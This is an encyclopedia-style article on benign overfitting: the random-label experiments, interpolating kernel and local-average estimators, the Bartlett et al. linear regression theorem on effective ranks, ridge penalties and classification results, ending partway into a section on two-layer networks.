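# Benign overfitting: when models that fit noisy data perfectly still predict well

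## The puzzle of the perfect fit, and the researchers who took it up (2016 to 2020)

Benign overfitting occurs when a statistical or machine learning model fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. Researchers first observed it in deep neural networks. From 2018 on, they also found it in much simpler methods, where they could prove theorems about it. In *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) proved the central theorem, which describes when linear regression overfits benignly.

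A training set pairs inputs, such as photographs, with labels, such as the name of what each photograph shows. *Interpolation* means fitting every training label exactly or, for a classifier, assigning every training point to its labeled class. *Label noise* is the part of the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs, such as measurement error or a cat marked as a dog. Because of noise, even an ideal predictor makes some errors on new data, so the useful measure of a model is its *excess risk*, which is its expected error on new data minus the lowest error achievable, either by any predictor or within the class of predictors under study. Overfitting is benign when the excess risk is close to zero even though the model has fitted all the noise. In this literature, "overfitting" refers only to fitting the noise and does not imply bad predictions.

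### Why a perfect fit looked like a mistake

Suppose the true value at each of eleven evenly spaced points on a line is 0, but the middle point is mislabeled as 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree ten or less passes through all eleven labels. Halfway between the first and second points, the polynomial's value is about 4.9, so a one-unit error in the middle label causes an error of nearly five units near the edge. A straight line fitted by least squares misses the bad label, but it is off by only 1/11 everywhere.

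Textbooks warned against fitting the training data perfectly. One standard work on nonparametric statistics says that a certain procedure may produce a function that "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate". The usual remedy is to accept some loss of accuracy on the training data to get a simpler model, by using fewer parameters, averaging over more neighbours, or adding a penalty on large parameters (explicit regularization). Much of the theory bounded the gap between training error and test error by some measure of the model class's capacity. Such bounds are informative only when the class is too small to fit pure noise.

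Modern neural networks are usually *overparameterized*, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Practitioners often train them until the training error is zero, yet the networks still predict well on new data. A few people knew about this puzzle long before deep learning took off. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces it to papers by Leo Breiman in 1995 and Peter Bartlett in 1998.

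### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), presented at a machine learning conference in 2017. They trained several standard image networks on the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which are divided into ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives their results without explicit regularization.

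| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

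All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and at least 99% on random labels, which took only a small constant factor longer to fit. Test accuracy with random labels necessarily fell to chance, because the labels had no relationship to the images. A larger Inception network, not tuned for the task, fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

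Capacity alone cannot explain why one run reached 85.75% test accuracy and the other 9.78%, because a network has the same capacity whichever labels it trains on. Rademacher complexity, a common measure of capacity, essentially measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. These networks fit them almost perfectly, so the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. Explicit regularization, the other classical explanation, improved test accuracy but does not account for most of it. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on the weights together raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

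The runs with partly random labels are more relevant to benign overfitting. Zhang and colleagues corrupted each CIFAR-10 label with a set probability, which they varied from 0 to 1 across runs. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, a network could therefore memorize the corrupted labels and still learn from the correct ones. This is weaker than benign overfitting because the test error grew with the noise.

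The same paper looked to linear models for a hint of an explanation. When a linear model has more parameters than training examples, infinitely many parameter vectors fit the data exactly, and the training method determines which one the model ends up with. For a single training example with input (1, 1) and label 2, any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). The shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly, here (1, 1), is called the *minimum-norm interpolator*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights of a linear model only along the directions of the training inputs. If it starts from zero in this example, it can only move along the line through (1, 1), so it arrives at the shortest solution. A preference for simpler solutions that comes from the training method or the data, with no penalty term added, is called *implicit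 regularization*.

Zhang and colleagues computed a minimum-norm fit to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by solving one large system of linear equations, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding an explicit penalty did not help. When they first applied a wavelet transform to the images, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. A smaller norm therefore does not guarantee better accuracy across different representations of the data, and they called the minimum-norm idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

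### Simpler methods that fit noise

If a linear system could do this, perhaps depth was beside the point. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, tested the idea on kernel methods. *Kernel regression* is linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of features that a similarity function between inputs, the kernel, defines. In practice one never writes the features down. The prediction at a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points,

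$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x_i, x),$$

and solving $n$ linear equations for the weights $\alpha_i$ gives the minimum-norm interpolator.

On six real datasets and two synthetic ones, kernel machines that interpolated did about as well on test data as any version that stopped training early. The synthetic results matter more because the lowest achievable error is known for those datasets. One of them had two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions. With 1% added label noise, the norm of the solution rose more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at the optimal level. With 10% noise, the classifiers were slightly worse than optimal. Belkin and his co-authors also proved that, for Gaussian kernels and noisy labels, the norm of any solution that fits the training data with a fixed margin must grow at least as fast as $A e^{B n^{1/d}}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$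 is the input dimension, and $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. Most existing error bounds for kernels grow with a power of the norm, so they become useless as data accumulate, even though the experiments showed good predictions in that setting.

Kernels are also directly tied to neural networks. When gradient descent trains a very wide network from a suitable random start, the weights barely move, and the network's output is close to a linear function of them. The kernel that describes such a network is called the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). It lets theorists apply results about linear models to these networks, though Bartlett and colleagues themselves described the setting as "somewhat unrealistic".

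The first proofs for noisy data concerned simpler rules that predict by averaging nearby labels. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, fits the training data exactly by construction, and statisticians have known since 1967 that in the limit of much data its error is at most twice the lowest achievable. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, improved on it by dividing the space between training points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolating linearly inside each. For evenly spread inputs in $d$ dimensions and a smooth true function, the excess squared error in the same limit is at most $2/(d+2)$ times the noise variance. This bound is half the noise variance in two dimensions and 2% of it in 98.

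Even that remainder can vanish. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, studied the predictor

$$f_n(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,\|x-x_i\|^{-a}}{\sum_i \|x-x_i\|^{-a}},$$

where the sums run over the training points within a distance $h$ of $x$. As $x$ approaches a training point, that point's weight goes to infinity, so the curve passes through its label exactly. A little further off the other neighbours count again and their noise averages out. A wrong label therefore leaves a narrow spike and hardly touches the rest of the curve, whereas in the polynomial example it bent everything. The exponent has to satisfy $0 < a < d/2$, which keeps the spikes thin enough that they add only a bounded factor to the variance. With that and a suitable $h$, the expected squared error shrinks at the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $\beta$ (at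 most 2) measures the smoothness of the true function. No method can guarantee a faster rate for functions of that smoothness.

Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak had shown in 1998 that a predictor of this type approaches the optimum, but not how fast. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) credits them with the first statistical guarantee for such rules. The spiky average shows that a predictor can fit noise exactly and still predict optimally. One could fairly object that nobody would choose such a peculiar estimator in practice, and that someone still has to tune $h$. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov left open whether overparameterized networks do anything similar.

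Belkin and colleagues argued in the paper on triangles that the spikes leave any interpolating classifier trained on noisy labels with small regions of error around the mislabeled points. Almost any input can be close to one of these regions even when their total volume is tiny. This would help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters very slightly to make a classifier fail.

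### From a colloquium to a collaboration

Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler say the puzzle emerged as a research topic during a programme at Berkeley's Simons Institute in spring 2017. Their paper grew out of a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on 13 and 14 March 2019. They posted it that June, and PNAS, the academy's journal, published it online on 24 April 2020 and in its 1 December issue. They credited an earlier grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and a Google research award.

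The large collaboration associated with the subject came after the theorem. NSF (2020) posted the call for proposals on 30 January 2020, with a deadline of 30 April, ten months after the theorem became public. The university announced the award on 25 August in a press release carried by BigDATAwire, *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project Studying Theoretical Basis* (2020). NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, gave $10 million over five years to a team led by Bartlett with the Berkeley statistician Bin Yu. A second team, led by René Vidal at Johns Hopkins University, got the same amount.

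The other investigators on the Berkeley-led team came from seven institutions: Alexander Rakhlin, Nike Sun and Elchanan Mossel from MIT; Andrea Montanari from Stanford; Roman Vershynin from UC Irvine; Mikhail Belkin from UC San Diego; Nathan Srebro from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago; Amit Daniely from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem; and Emmanuel Abbe from EPFL in Lausanne. Belkin and Rakhlin had contributed to the interpolation results of 2018. Long and Lugosi were not among the named investigators. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists the team's working hypotheses: overparameterization makes optimization efficient, interpolation with implicit regularization makes good prediction possible, and depth gives richer representations by composing simple functions.

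NSF's part of the Berkeley award was $2 million, according to the record reproduced on Grantome, and ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025. Members of both teams met again on 25 and 26 September 2025 to report on the fifth year. The foundation's programme page lists the programme as closed, and neither that page nor the foundation's account of the meeting mentions an extension.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) included two of the three hypotheses as conjectures in their long survey *Deep learning*. They acknowledged that none of the results they reviewed showed that depth helps either optimization or prediction on new data. Their main idea about benign overfitting is that an interpolating predictor splits into two parts, $\hat f = \hat f_0 + \Delta$. $\hat f_0$ is simple and does the predicting, while $\Delta$ is spiky, fits the noise, and in favourable cases does little harm.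 For the local average above, $\hat f_0$ is an ordinary smooth average and $\Delta$ is the set of spikes.

In linear regression, the split depends on how the inputs vary. Photographs, for instance, differ a great deal in overall brightness and very little in the grain of any one small patch. Statisticians find the principal directions of such variation and list the variances along them, called the *covariance eigenvalues*, from largest to smallest. The few high-variance directions, the *head*, can carry the signal, and the many low-variance directions, the *tail*, can absorb the noise. The tail's ability to do this depends on how many directions effectively share the noise, which the *effective rank* measures by weighting the count by how equal the variances are. A thousand tail directions of equal variance count as a thousand, but if one of them has nearly all the variance, they count as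 little more than one. When the effective rank is large compared with the number of examples, the tail affects the fit much as an explicit penalty would. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin called this effect of the data "self-induced regularization" to distinguish it from gradient descent's tendency to find short solutions.

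## Linear regression: when fitting the noise does no harm (2019 to 2023)

Bartlett and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix mainly determine when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. Their bounds hold for any finite number of training examples.

### The model

Each input $x$ is a vector, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, and each label $y$ is a real number. The matrix $\Sigma = E[xx^\top]$ is the covariance of the inputs, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and $\theta^*$ is the parameter vector with the lowest expected squared error. The excess risk of any other vector $\theta$ is

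$$R(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the coordinate along the $i$-th principal direction. An error in a direction of variance 0.001 therefore costs a thousandth of what the same error costs in a direction of variance 1. Low-variance directions are a cheap place to put mistakes.

The theorem makes several assumptions. Inputs and labels have mean zero. The coordinates of the input along the principal directions are independent and, once rescaled to variance 1, sub-Gaussian, so extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The average label at each input is a linear function of that input. The noise around this average is also sub-Gaussian, with variance at least $\sigma^2$ at every input. The inputs vary in enough directions that a perfect fit always exists. Jointly Gaussian data with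 mean zero satisfy all of these assumptions if the covariance matrix of the inputs has more than $n$ nonzero eigenvalues.

If the $n$ training inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$, the minimum-norm interpolator is

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

The $n \times n$ matrix $XX^\top$, called the *Gram matrix*, contains the inner product of every pair of training inputs. For the single example with input (1, 1) and label 2, this matrix is the number 2, and the formula gives (1, 1), the shortest solution found earlier.

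### Two effective ranks and one theorem

Let $s_k = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$ be the total variance of the tail that remains after the first $k$ directions. Bartlett and colleagues measure the effective rank of this tail in two ways:

$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

When all the tail eigenvalues are equal, so are $r_k$ and $R_k$. Otherwise $r_k$ is smaller. For one eigenvalue of 1 followed by 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01, $r_0$ is 101 and $R_0$ is about 5,100. In general, $r_k \le R_k \le r_k^2$.

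The smaller rank fixes where the head ends and the tail begins:

$$k^* = \min\{k \ge 0 : r_k \ge bn\},$$

where $b$ is a constant above 1 that depends only on the sub-Gaussian scale of the inputs. If $k^*$ exceeds a certain fixed fraction of $n$, or no such $k$ exists, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$, and overfitting does real harm. Otherwise, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

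$$R(\hat\theta) \le c\,\|\theta^*\|^2\lambda_1 \max\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\ \tfrac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\} + c\,\ln(1/\delta)\,\sigma_y^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the sub-Gaussian scale of the noise. The first part is the error in learning the signal, and the second is the damage from the noise. For the noise, Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form,

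$$E\,R(\hat\theta) \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

This lower bound makes the condition necessary as well as sufficient. The noise does little harm only when, compared with $n$, the head is short and the effective rank of the tail is large. But the signal part is small only if $r_0$, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, is small compared with $n$. So the tail needs very many directions whose total variance is small.

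### Where the noise goes

The proof starts by writing the labels as $y = X\theta^* + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the vector of noise. The estimator is linear in the labels, so it is the sum of the estimates from fitting the noiseless labels $X\theta^*$ and fitting the noise $\varepsilon$ alone. The proof can therefore bound the two errors separately.

The Gram matrix splits too, into a part from the head and a part from the tail. Each diagonal entry of the tail's part is the squared length of one training input's tail, which is close to $s = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$. The entries off the diagonal are inner products between the tails of different inputs. When the tail has many directions of similar variance, these are small, because independent random vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. Bartlett and colleagues proved that once $r_k \ge bn$, all $n$ eigenvalues of the tail's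 Gram matrix lie within a constant factor of $s$. As the rank grows further, the matrix approaches $s$ times the identity, so

$$XX^\top \approx X_{\text{head}}X_{\text{head}}^\top + sI.$$

Substituting this into the formula for $\hat\theta$ turns the head coordinates into $X_{\text{head}}^\top(X_{\text{head}}X_{\text{head}}^\top + sI)^{-1}y$. This is the formula for *ridge regression*, the standard method that minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the squared length of the parameters. Here the penalty has weight $s$, which comes from the tail alone.

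In the head, the noise then does the same damage as in ordinary least squares with $k$ parameters, about $\sigma^2 k/n$.

Suppose the tail has 100,000 directions of variance 0.001 each, and there are 1,000 training examples. The tail of a training input then has squared length of about 100. To fit an error of 1 in that input's label, the model adds a hundredth of this tail vector to its parameters, which moves the prediction at that input by 1. The tail of a new input typically has an inner product of only about 0.3 with the old one, so the prediction there moves by about 0.003. A thousand such shifts with random signs add up to about 0.1, which gives a squared error of about 0.01. In symbols, this squared error is $\sigma^2 n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2/s^2 = \sigma^2 n/R_k$.

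In a lecture at the Newton Institute in Cambridge, *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, Bartlett (2022) placed the predictor's simple part $\hat f_0$ in the first $k^*$ directions and its spiky part $\Delta$ in the rest.

### Three tails

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten head eigenvalues equal to 1, and a signal that lies entirely in the head, with $\|\theta^*\| = 1$. The table compares three possible tails, ignoring the constants in the theorem.

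| Tail | Total tail variance | $r_{10}$ and $R_{10}$ | Error from noise | Share of the signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and thin: 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.001 | 100 | 100,000 | about $0.02\sigma^2$ | about 10/11 |
| Short: 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | at least of the order of $\sigma^2$ | almost all |
| Long and thick: 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | about $0.01\sigma^2$ | about 1/11 |

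Overfitting is benign with the long, thin tail. The head contributes 10/1,000 and the tail 1,000/100,000 to the noise term, for a total of 0.02. The tail also acts as a penalty of 100, but 1,000 examples in directions of variance 1 outweigh it, so the model keeps $1000/(1000+100)$ of the signal.

The short tail has the same total variance but overfits badly. Its effective rank only equals the number of examples, so the tails of different inputs overlap too much to stop the noise fitted in one example from affecting predictions on other inputs. The noise adds far more than $\sigma^2$ to the error. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) worked out the exact risk when the number of parameters $p$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together. For equal variances, the error from noise is $\sigma^2/(p/n-1)$, which is about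 $100\sigma^2$ for 1,010 parameters and 1,000 examples. It falls to $\sigma^2$ at 2,000 parameters and keeps falling as more are added.

The long, thick tail has 100,000 directions of variance 0.1. It absorbs the noise very well, but it also acts as a penalty of 10,000 and shrinks the signal to $1000/(1000+10000)$ of its size. With no head directions removed, $r_0$ is already 10,010, about ten times the number of examples. Ignoring constants, $k^*$ is therefore 0, and the ten directions that carry the signal count as part of the tail. The model fits every training label but predicts values close to zero everywhere else.

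The theorem's constants are unspecified, so these figures could be off by a large factor. A sharper approximation to the risk, which *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) takes from earlier work, suggests they are not. For the long, thin tail, it gives $0.018\sigma^2$ from noise and 0.008 from lost signal. For the short tail, it gives about $100\sigma^2$ from noise. For the long, thick tail, it gives $0.010\sigma^2$ from noise and, out of a possible 1, 0.83 from lost signal.

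### Which spectra are benign

In their second theorem, Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariances *benign* if, with the largest eigenvalue fixed at 1, the quantities $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all go to zero as $n$ grows. They then test two families of eigenvalues.

The first is a fixed covariance in an infinite-dimensional space, with

$$\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}\,\ln^{-\beta}\!\big((k+1)e/2\big).$$

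Overfitting is benign if and only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. If $\alpha$ is larger than 1, $r_k$ grows only in proportion to $k$, so $k^*$ is a fixed fraction of $n$ and the noise term does not shrink toward zero as $n$ grows. If $\alpha$ is smaller than 1, or equals 1 with $\beta \le 1$, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum. They must fall just fast enough for the sum to be finite. Even then, $k^*$ is of the order of $n/\ln n$, so the noise term shrinks very slowly, roughly like $1/\ln n$, which is still about 0.07 at a million examples.

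In finite dimension there is much more room. The second family adds a small amount $\epsilon_n$ of equal variance in every direction to eigenvalues that decay exponentially:

$$\lambda_k = \gamma_k + \epsilon_n \ \text{ for } k \le p_n, \qquad \gamma_k \text{ of the order of } e^{-k/\tau}.$$

Overfitting with such a spectrum would not be benign without the added variance. With it, overfitting is benign if and only if the dimension $p_n$ grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance $\epsilon_n p_n$ is small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small in $n$. If the total were exponentially small, the number of decaying directions above the added variance would be proportional to $n$, and the head would be too long. If $p_n = n^2$ and the added variance totals 1, the excess risk is of the order of $(\ln n)/n$, or about 0.00001 at a million examples. Bartlett and colleagues concluded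 that benign overfitting is generic for data in a large but finite dimension and unusual in infinite dimensions.

These conditions are easy to upset, though. Imanov and colleagues constructed pairs of covariances whose difference becomes negligible next to their largest eigenvalue, yet the error from noise vanishes for one and settles at about $0.17\sigma^2$ for the other. Raising 1,000 of the long, thin tail's 100,000 eigenvalues from 0.001 to 0.1 has a similar effect. By the formula they use, the error from noise rises from about $0.02\sigma^2$ to about $0.19\sigma^2$, although no variance changes by more than a tenth of the largest. The danger comes from changing about as many directions as there are examples, and changing only a few is much safer. If the error from noise is $\sigma^2 v/(1-v)$, a rank-$k$ change to the covariance, however large, moves $v$ by at most $3k/n$.

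### What the model learns of the signal

The 2020 theorem is much less precise about the signal than about the noise. For the long, thin tail, $r_0$ is 110, so the signal bound is $\sqrt{110/1000}$, or about 0.33, forty times the actual loss. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, closed most of this gap. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version by Tsigler and Bartlett in 2023. They allow an explicit ridge penalty $\mu$, with $\mu = 0$ for the minimum-norm interpolator, and bound the signal error, up to a constant factor, by

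$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2} \;+\; \left(\frac{\mu+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{n}\right)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\theta_i^{*2}}{\lambda_i}.$$

The first sum is the signal in the tail, nearly all of which the model misses. The second is the error from shrinking the head, which depends on the explicit penalty plus the tail's total variance. For the long, thin tail, the first sum is zero and the second is $(100/1000)^2 = 0.01$.

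Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate the trade-off with a small simulation. They drew 60 noisy points from the curve $\cos(3x)$ and fitted them with cosines of increasing frequency. Three cosines gave the best fit, and 50 overfitted badly. With 2,000 equally weighted cosines, the minimum-norm fit passed through every point and stayed near zero in between, much as it does with the long, thick tail. When they divided the $m$-th cosine by $m$, the fit followed the true curve and used the high frequencies to reach the noisy points. They call this benign overfitting, which is fair for one small dataset. By the standard of the second theorem, however, variances that fall as $1/m^2$ fall too quickly for the damage to vanish as data accumulate.

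They also dropped the assumption that the coordinates of the input are independent. The argument instead requires the eigenvalues of the tail's Gram matrix, plus any penalty, to stay within a constant factor of one another. For sub-Gaussian inputs without a penalty, this amounts to a large effective rank and a guarantee that no training input has an unusually short tail. To see why the guarantee is needed, suppose we multiply each input by $\sqrt2$ or 0, depending on a coin flip. The covariance doesn't change and the inputs are still sub-Gaussian, but about half of them are now zero, and no linear model can fit a nonzero label at a zero input. With some extra conditions, the approach extends to inputs with much heavier tails than sub-Gaussian ones.

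Their lower bounds still need stronger assumptions, such as independent coordinates for the noise and random signs in $\theta^*$ for the signal, so the actual error for a particular distribution could be lower than the upper bound.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

If the tail already acts as a penalty, an explicit one may be redundant. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez noticed this independently in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero* (2020), which they first posted in May 2018, a year before the theorem. They predicted ten chemical measurements in the livers of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the fit needed a clearly positive penalty. With all 3,116, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and close to the best for four others.

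They also proved that useless inputs can have the same effect as a ridge penalty. If we add $q$ columns of random numbers with variance $\mu/q$ to any linear regression, the predictions of the minimum-norm fit converge to those of ridge regression with penalty $\mu$ as $q$ grows, because the Gram matrix of the random columns tends to $\mu I$ by the law of large numbers.

A tail can also supply too large a penalty, and then the best explicit penalty is negative. In the long, thick tail, a penalty of −5,000 would cancel about half of the 10,000 that the tail supplies. The share of the signal that survives would rise from 1/11 to about 1/6, while the error from noise would rise from about $0.01\sigma^2$ to just over $0.04\sigma^2$. This would reduce the total error if the signal is strong. In one simulation by Kobak and colleagues, with 64 examples and 1,000 correlated predictors, the best penalty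 was −150.

Tsigler and Bartlett gave general conditions under which the optimal penalty is negative: little noise, little signal in the tail, and an effective rank that jumps from the order of $n$ or below to far above it. The noise has to be small because lowering the penalty always increases the error that noise causes. They do not know whether all these conditions are necessary.

The best penalty depends on the direction of the signal $\theta^*$, which is why this result seems to contradict earlier theory, in which some positive penalty is always best. Hastie and colleagues found that a positive penalty is best when $\theta^*$ has no particular relation to the principal directions, but that the best penalty can shrink to zero when $\theta^*$ lines up with the high-variance ones. Kobak and colleagues argue that real data often look like the second case, since regressions that keep only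 the high-variance directions tend to work well. Multiplying the minimum-norm solution by a constant above 1 corrects the excess shrinkage more directly. On data from the paper by Kobak and colleagues, *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) found that this worked slightly better than the best negative penalty, and that both beat the plain minimum-norm fit.

### How far the theorem reaches

Bartlett and colleagues were cautious about extending these results to neural networks. Their 2020 theorem does not apply to the neural tangent kernel, because the kernel's features are not a linear transformation of independent variables. The kernel is otherwise promising, since its eigenvalues can decay slowly under reasonable assumptions and its dimension is very large but finite. Tsigler and Bartlett later removed this restriction on the features, and they mention kernel regression as an application. Applying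 their result still requires working out the eigenvalues and checking the condition on the tail, which is rarely easy.

The results also rely on the strong assumption that the average label is a linear function of the input. In their 2020 paper, Bartlett and colleagues asked whether the results hold without it. Tsigler and Bartlett cite a counterexample by Ohad Shamir in which the noise depends on the inputs and their bounds fail, even though the tail's Gram matrix is well behaved. Bartlett and colleagues also left open the cases of losses other than squared error and interpolators other than the minimum-norm one. They conjectured that slowly decaying eigenvalues in a large but finite dimension might matter for deep networks too, and called extending the results to such networks the most interesting open problem.

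## Classification and two-layer neural networks (2021 to 2025)

A classifier for two classes, labeled +1 and −1, predicts by taking the sign of its output. Shrinking every output towards zero doesn't change the signs, so it can ruin a regression without affecting classification. Suppose the long, thick tail of the previous section has its total variance of 10,000 spread over ten million directions instead of 100,000. The minimum-norm fit still keeps only about 1/11 of the signal, so as a regression it is hardly better than always predicting zero. But if each label is the sign of one head coordinate, the fit puts a weight of about 0.07 on that coordinate, and everything else adds a random error of only about 0.013 to a prediction. The classifier then gets the wrong sign on about 6% of new inputs.

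Muthukumar and colleagues studied this gap in 2021. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) describes their model, which has $n$ examples and $n^s$ input directions, with $s > 1$. In the model, $n^r$ directions have variance $n^{s-q-r}$, the rest have variance about 1, and the label is the sign of one high-variance coordinate. As $n$ grows, the error of the minimum-norm classifier tends to zero if $q + r < (s+1)/2$ and to one half if $q + r$ is larger. Regression needs a stricter condition, because the shrinkage formula of the previous section shows that the fit keeps the signal only if $q + r < 1$. With $s = 2$, classification works for $q + r$ up to 1.5.

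Regression and classification can also react differently to the same change in the inputs. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, derived a numerical label and its sign from one underlying score, then compared learning from two sets of inputs separately and together. In one of their constructions, overfitting is harmful for both tasks with either set alone, and combining the sets makes it benign for classification but not for regression. In another, overfitting is benign for both tasks with either set alone, but combining the sets makes it harmful for regression only. They also found pairs of input sets that are benign for classification separately but not when combined.

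### Two clusters and the widest margin

Much of the theory of benign classification uses one data model. A coin flip chooses the true class $\tilde y = \pm 1$, and the input is

$$x = \tilde y\,\mu + z,$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed vector in $p$ dimensions (no longer the ridge penalty of the previous section) and $z$ is random, with mean zero and a variance of about 1 in every direction. The inputs therefore form two clusters centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. Finally, a fraction $\eta$ of the labels flip. If the flips are random, no classifier can have an error below $\eta$ on new noisy labels, so overfitting is benign when the error is close to $\eta$.

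With $p = 100{,}000$ and $\|\mu\| = 10$, the centres are 20 apart, while a typical point is about 316 from its own centre. Anyone who knew $\mu$ could still classify almost perfectly, because the spread along the direction of $\mu$ is only 1. The hard part is finding that direction from a few examples, some of them mislabeled.

The usual training objective for classifiers is the *logistic loss*, $\ln(1+e^{-y f(x)})$ for an output $f(x)$ and label $y$. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the direction of the *maximum-margin classifier*, the shortest vector $w$ with $y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every training example. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that this classifier can overfit benignly even if an adversary picks which labels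 to flip. They need a small enough $\eta$, a dimension $p$ that is a large multiple of both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2\ln(n/\delta)$, and a $\|\mu\|^2$ well above $\ln(n/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is then at most

$$\eta + \exp\left(-c\,\frac{\|\mu\|^4}{p}\right).$$

Suppose that only $s$ of the $p$ inputs carry information about the class, each of them weakly. Then $\|\mu\|^2$ is proportional to $s$, and for a fixed number of examples the bound approaches $\eta$ if $s$ grows faster than $\sqrt p$. This condition is close to the best possible, since Jiashun Jin showed in 2009 that learning is impossible, even with clean labels, when $s$ is of the order of $\sqrt p$ or less. The useless inputs let the classifier fit mislabeled examples with little effect on its other predictions, but too many of them obscure the signal. Chatterji and Long saw both effects in a simulation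 with 100 examples, 5% of them mislabeled, and 100 inputs that each agreed with the true class 70% of the time. As they added useless inputs, the test error first fell and then rose, while the training error stayed at zero.

The maximum-margin classifier can be the same vector as the minimum-norm interpolator. *Support vectors* are the training examples that lie exactly on the margin, with $y_i\, w \cdot x_i = 1$, which means $w \cdot x_i = y_i$ because the labels are $\pm1$. If every example is a support vector, $w$ fits the labels exactly as numbers, and no shorter vector does. This happens in high dimension because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so fitting each one takes a separate component of $w$, and pushing any output past 1 would only make $w$ longer. Muthukumar and colleagues used this equivalence to study the maximum-margin classifier through least squares. A 2023 paper on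 margin maximization by Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro gives a sufficient condition: the squared length of every input far exceeds $n$ times the largest inner product between two inputs, with an adjustment for unequal lengths. Tsigler and colleagues point out that the assumptions of Chatterji and Long already imply this condition. In this regime, training on the logistic loss and fitting by least squares lead to the same classifier.

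### A network that fits the wrong labels

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, moved from linear classifiers to a trained neural network on the same two clusters. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

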